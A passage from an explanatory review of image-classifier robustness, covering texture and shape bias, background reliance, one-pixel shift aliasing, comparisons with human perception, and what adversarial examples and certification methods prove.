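This result may partly be an artifact of the measurement. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the finished pictures are still almost random and will vary in nearly every direction. A high count could then be another sign that small changes fool the network. The study describes how little a picture needs to resemble a cat for such networks to label it "cat", but it does not explain why training produces such large regions.

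### Texture, shape and background

Visible changes, such as a copper teapot or a new background, also cause errors. Faint patterns don't explain these errors, which suggest that networks rely on different visible clues from people. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time and a ResNet-50's only 22.1 percent.

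The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 percent of the time. It was also more accurate under most kinds of noise and distortion, though not blur.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that the misleading texture covered the background of the test pictures as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

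Burgert and colleagues instead removed one clue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. With texture smoothed away, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy. When they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62 percent, so much of the weakness came from how the ordinary one was trained.

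The two studies measure different things. A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify images fairly well without texture. A network can also learn to use the background if it helps in training, though neither study isolates that effect. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that links green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog. Malik and colleagues caused large drops in accuracy by redrawing backgrounds, which fits this explanation.

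### Shifts of a single pixel

Tiny shifts in an image's position need another explanation, because they leave texture, shape and background almost unchanged. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the problem to how networks shrink an image as it passes through their layers. A layer that keeps every second value in the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 outputs 0, 0, 0, but if the image moves by one pixel, it outputs 1, 1, 1. The sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing, implies that the layer should smooth out such fine detail before discarding values, but common designs did not.

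Training on shifted pictures does not fully solve this. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures very similar to typical training pictures. The large models that Shifman and Weiss tested six years later still had the problem.

The redesigned transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* was designed to avoid the sampling error and, as expected, resisted shifts better than the ordinary transformers it was compared with. Among those ordinary transformers, the plain ViT did worst when a shift moved part of the picture out of view, but it did better than several others when the shift was less than a pixel. The sampling error therefore cannot be the only reason that shifts cause mistakes.

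### How people compare

People have more time to look at a picture than a network does, so researchers limit their viewing time. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further processing in the brain, and people still relied on shape. Burgert and colleagues allowed only 200 milliseconds, and people still coped far better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with pictures whose pieces had been shuffled. A longer look therefore does not explain people's advantage.

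Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the kind of subtle change that makes a network call an elephant a clock also influences people. The effect on people is much weaker than misclassification, however. A person might find one picture of an elephant slightly more clock-like than another and still have no doubt that both show elephants.

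Other studies tested whether people can make sense of a network's wrong answers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people reliably predicted the label a machine would choose, even for pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement with networks was weak and varied widely across people and pictures. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for which pictures and answer options were used. Some people seem to have guessed from superficial clues such as color. Predicting a machine's label is also a different task from seeing the labeled object in the picture, so the first paper's result is weak evidence that people and networks see alike.

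All these comparisons favor people in one respect. A tool can search for the picture most likely to fool a particular network, but nobody can compute a gradient for a person or have one person label a million pictures. The studies of altered pictures therefore mostly test whether a network's errors transfer to people. They do not rule out that some small change could fool a person.

### What a found error proves

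A single adversarial image proves that the model fails somewhere within the allowed changes, provided that the correct label still applies, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use. In the linear example, a coordinated change of 0.01 per value moves the score by 1.5, which is enough to cause an error on a picture with a score of 1. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by 0.004, about 1/260 of the distance to an error, so a camera's random noise would practically never cause the failure.

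An operator needs correctly labeled pictures drawn at random from actual use to estimate the ordinary failure rate. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 of them, its true error rate is probably below 0.3 percent. Scene edits and settings that also cause errors on new pictures are more worrying than an error on one picture, but they were still chosen because they caused errors, so their success rates don't show how often such changes occur by chance.

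A failed search proves even less because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a stronger attack might still succeed. If every attack tried fails on 70 of 100 pictures, the model withstands all the allowed changes on at most 70, and possibly far fewer.

Formal certification can prove that no change within a set bound will cause an error. For the linear classifier above, no change of up to 0.01 per value can move the score by more than about 1.5, so a picture with a score of 2 is safe from all such changes. Deep networks need more elaborate methods, and Gorton and Lewis name verification and randomized smoothing. Verification can work by tracking the range of values that each part of the network could produce. For example, an input between 0.4 and 0.6 multiplied by a weight of −2 gives a result between −1.2 and −0.8. If the correct class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's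 highest, no allowed change can cause an error. These ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to prove that a safe picture is safe. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size can alter that answer. Either guarantee applies only to the picture tested and the kind of change covered, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not rule out errors caused by a rotation or a new background.
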